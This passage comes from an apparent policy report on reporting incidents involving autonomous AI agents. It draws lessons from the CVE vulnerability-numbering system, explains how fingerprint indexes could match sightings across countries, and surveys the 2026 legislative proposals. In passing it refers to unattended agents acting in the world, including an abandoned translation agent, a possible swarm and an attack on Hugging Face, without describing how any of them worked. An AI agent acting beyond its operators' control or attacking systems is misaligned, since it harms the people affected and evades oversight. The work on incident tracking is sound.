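The alternative to a central body is to leave reports with whoever received them and add a common record and shared identifiers. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that no federated framework yet existed for systematically reporting AI incidents. Security teams have had a similar framework for software flaws since 1999.

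Before September 1999, security tools often used different names for the same flaw, so a company with two warnings could not easily tell whether it had one problem or two. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list, which opened that month with 321 entries as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). MITRE still coordinates the system with US government money, but several hundred software companies, response teams and other organisations around the world assign the CVE numbers.

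Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, shows how this works. In November 2021 a security researcher at Alibaba reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the software. Apache can assign CVE numbers for its own products, and it gave the flaw the number CVE-2021-44228. An organisation can reserve a number before it publishes any details, which gives it time to prepare a repair. Once the record was public in December, anyone could look up the flaw by the same number, whatever their suppliers called it. The first repair was incomplete, and the remaining flaw got its own number. When two numbers turn out to describe one flaw, the CVE programme marks one as rejected and directs users to the other.

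A system for sightings could copy much of this, but the two problems differ in important ways:

| Question | Software flaw | Sighting of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can assign the number? | Often the maker of the software | The body that receives the report, since the operator is usually unknown |
| What does the number refer to? | A defect in a named product | One observation at one place and time |
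| How can someone check it? | By reproducing the flaw | By examining saved traces and asking operators or hosts |
| How do analysts handle duplicates? | They reject one of the numbers | They keep both reports and record that they describe one event |

Claims that several sightings belong together would also need their own identifiers. Suppose the German response team had registered the wiki posts as DE-17 and an American team had registered the Hugging Face attack as US-203. An analyst could have grouped them as G-9, with the note "same operator, moderate confidence". A colleague who thought a single swarm was responsible would have had to record that as a separate claim.

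Shared identifiers would not make analysts agree. Security companies have long disagreed about how to group human attackers. CrowdStrike calls one group of Russian hackers Cozy Bear, while Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard and others call it APT29. The names differ partly because each company uses its own evidence to decide what belongs to a group. Deciding which sightings belong to one swarm is much more like identifying these groups than like numbering software flaws.

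The linked bodies could not find the matches from numbers either, but they could find them by sharing an index of digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same code, but nobody can easily work backwards from the code to a long, unusual text. A team in Vienna could therefore discover that a team in Washington had the same strange phrase, and phone them, without either team sending the other a log.

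Changing one letter of a post produces a completely different fingerprint, so an index of whole posts would miss near copies. Fingerprinting also gives internet addresses little protection. The older address format, which is still common, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer could calculate the fingerprint of every one and find the match. The bodies would need a more secure method for comparing addresses.

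### The funding scare of 2025

CVE also shows that a system with hundreds of participants can still have a single point of failure. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that its government contract to run CVE would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Existing numbers would have remained valid without the extension, but no other organisation was ready to take over the shared list.

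Others quickly began preparing alternatives. Some of the board's members announced a nonprofit foundation to take over CVE, and ENISA opened a European vulnerability database in May. A response team in Luxembourg started GCVE, in which each participating organisation issues numbers under its own prefix without needing a central office to allocate them.

A system for sightings could be designed this way from the start, with separate prefixes, copies of the index in several countries and more than one funder. Its main weakness would be that nobody is clearly in charge. If the teacher's report matched one in another country, each body might assume the other was investigating, so the members would need a rule about who leads and who replies to her.

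### Current proposals

The proposals under discussion in early December 2026 would send reports to different places:

| Proposal | Who supports it | Who would receive reports | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal incident database | The Future Society and several think tanks | A federal body still to be chosen | Policy proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, among others | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | Bill in Congress |
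| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | The federal government | Outline of a bill |
| Independent reporting in New York | Matias and Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab | No single body; a state agency already monitors incidents | Policy memo |
| Putting CIRCIA into effect | Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit | CISA | Testimony about an existing law |
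| Manchester Compact | The British government | No body named yet | Planned for the G20 in 2027 |

The Future Society wants compulsory reports of the worst events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary reports of near misses and operational failures. A report about the German wiki would have been voluntary at best. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a database with sweeping requirements would burden companies and might not produce much useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, which would spare analysts many false alarms but exclude most of the sightings that volunteers pieced together.

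The FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating a central body for developers' reports. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, describes a new under secretary who would receive incident reports, write rules and license outside verifiers. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have 72 hours to report, and three of the bill's four triggers for a critical safety incident require no harm. The bill could therefore cover more of the events of 2026 than California's law does. The under secretary would work in the Commerce Department, which includes CAISSI, and so would have technical experts nearby.

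But FAI, a think tank, points out that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency. Companies would therefore be admitting problems to a department that could shut down their product. Aviation avoids this by having NASA receive pilots' reports. The bill would also override new state laws on incident reporting, which would stop the number of offices from growing but prevent a state from trying something better.

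The SAFE AI Act (unrelated to the industry exchange called SAFE) would require the leading AI companies to report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. It would leave states free to go further. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Whether any such law covers tests matters a lot. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require incident reporting after a model is deployed, which would probably leave out the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications, because both began in tests. GovAI recommends including incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for more reliable attribution of agents and rules on which data developers must preserve, either of which would make matching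 much easier for any clearinghouse, central or linked.

Matias and Zhang wrote their memo in response to New York's RAISE Act, which governs the developers of the largest models. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the risk from agents, and that an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is used would be better criteria. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of a freely downloadable model cannot observe what others do with it. This is the proposal most likely to catch the abandoned translation agent, because the companies hosting it might have a duty to report it.

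They also want infrastructure that makes reporting easier, and strong standards on conflicts of interest. New York could have such a conflict because its new agency, DIGIT, both monitors incidents and enforces the law.

In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to urge Congress to strengthen the country's institutions. According to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, Leiserson told the subcommittee on 2 December that gaps in reporting could keep regulators from spotting threats across the private sector, and that until CIRCIA takes effect, incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way". Putting the law into effect would require no new agency. But the proposed rule covers harm to the reporting company's own systems, so CISA would hear from more victims but learn little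 more from the agents' operators.

Another witness, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted companies to report serious incidents to "any relevant federal regulators". Depending on how Congress wrote this requirement, it could bring in more reports but scatter them among agencies.

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain wants international agreement first and will introduce dedicated legislation later. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for the Manchester Compact, including that developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. China belongs to the G20, so the compact could in principle reach companies such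 as Tencent, which never signed the White House accord. But a principle of quick reporting doesn't settle who should receive the reports, or whether a German agency may see what a company told a British one.

Britain has some experience to build on. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Shaffer Shane had earlier proposed that the government's technology department pilot a database of AI incidents. The pilot would start with the most urgent gap, and the database might eventually collect reports from every British regulator. This would give other countries one British contact for AI incidents, but a wiki owner would still need a way to send in a report.
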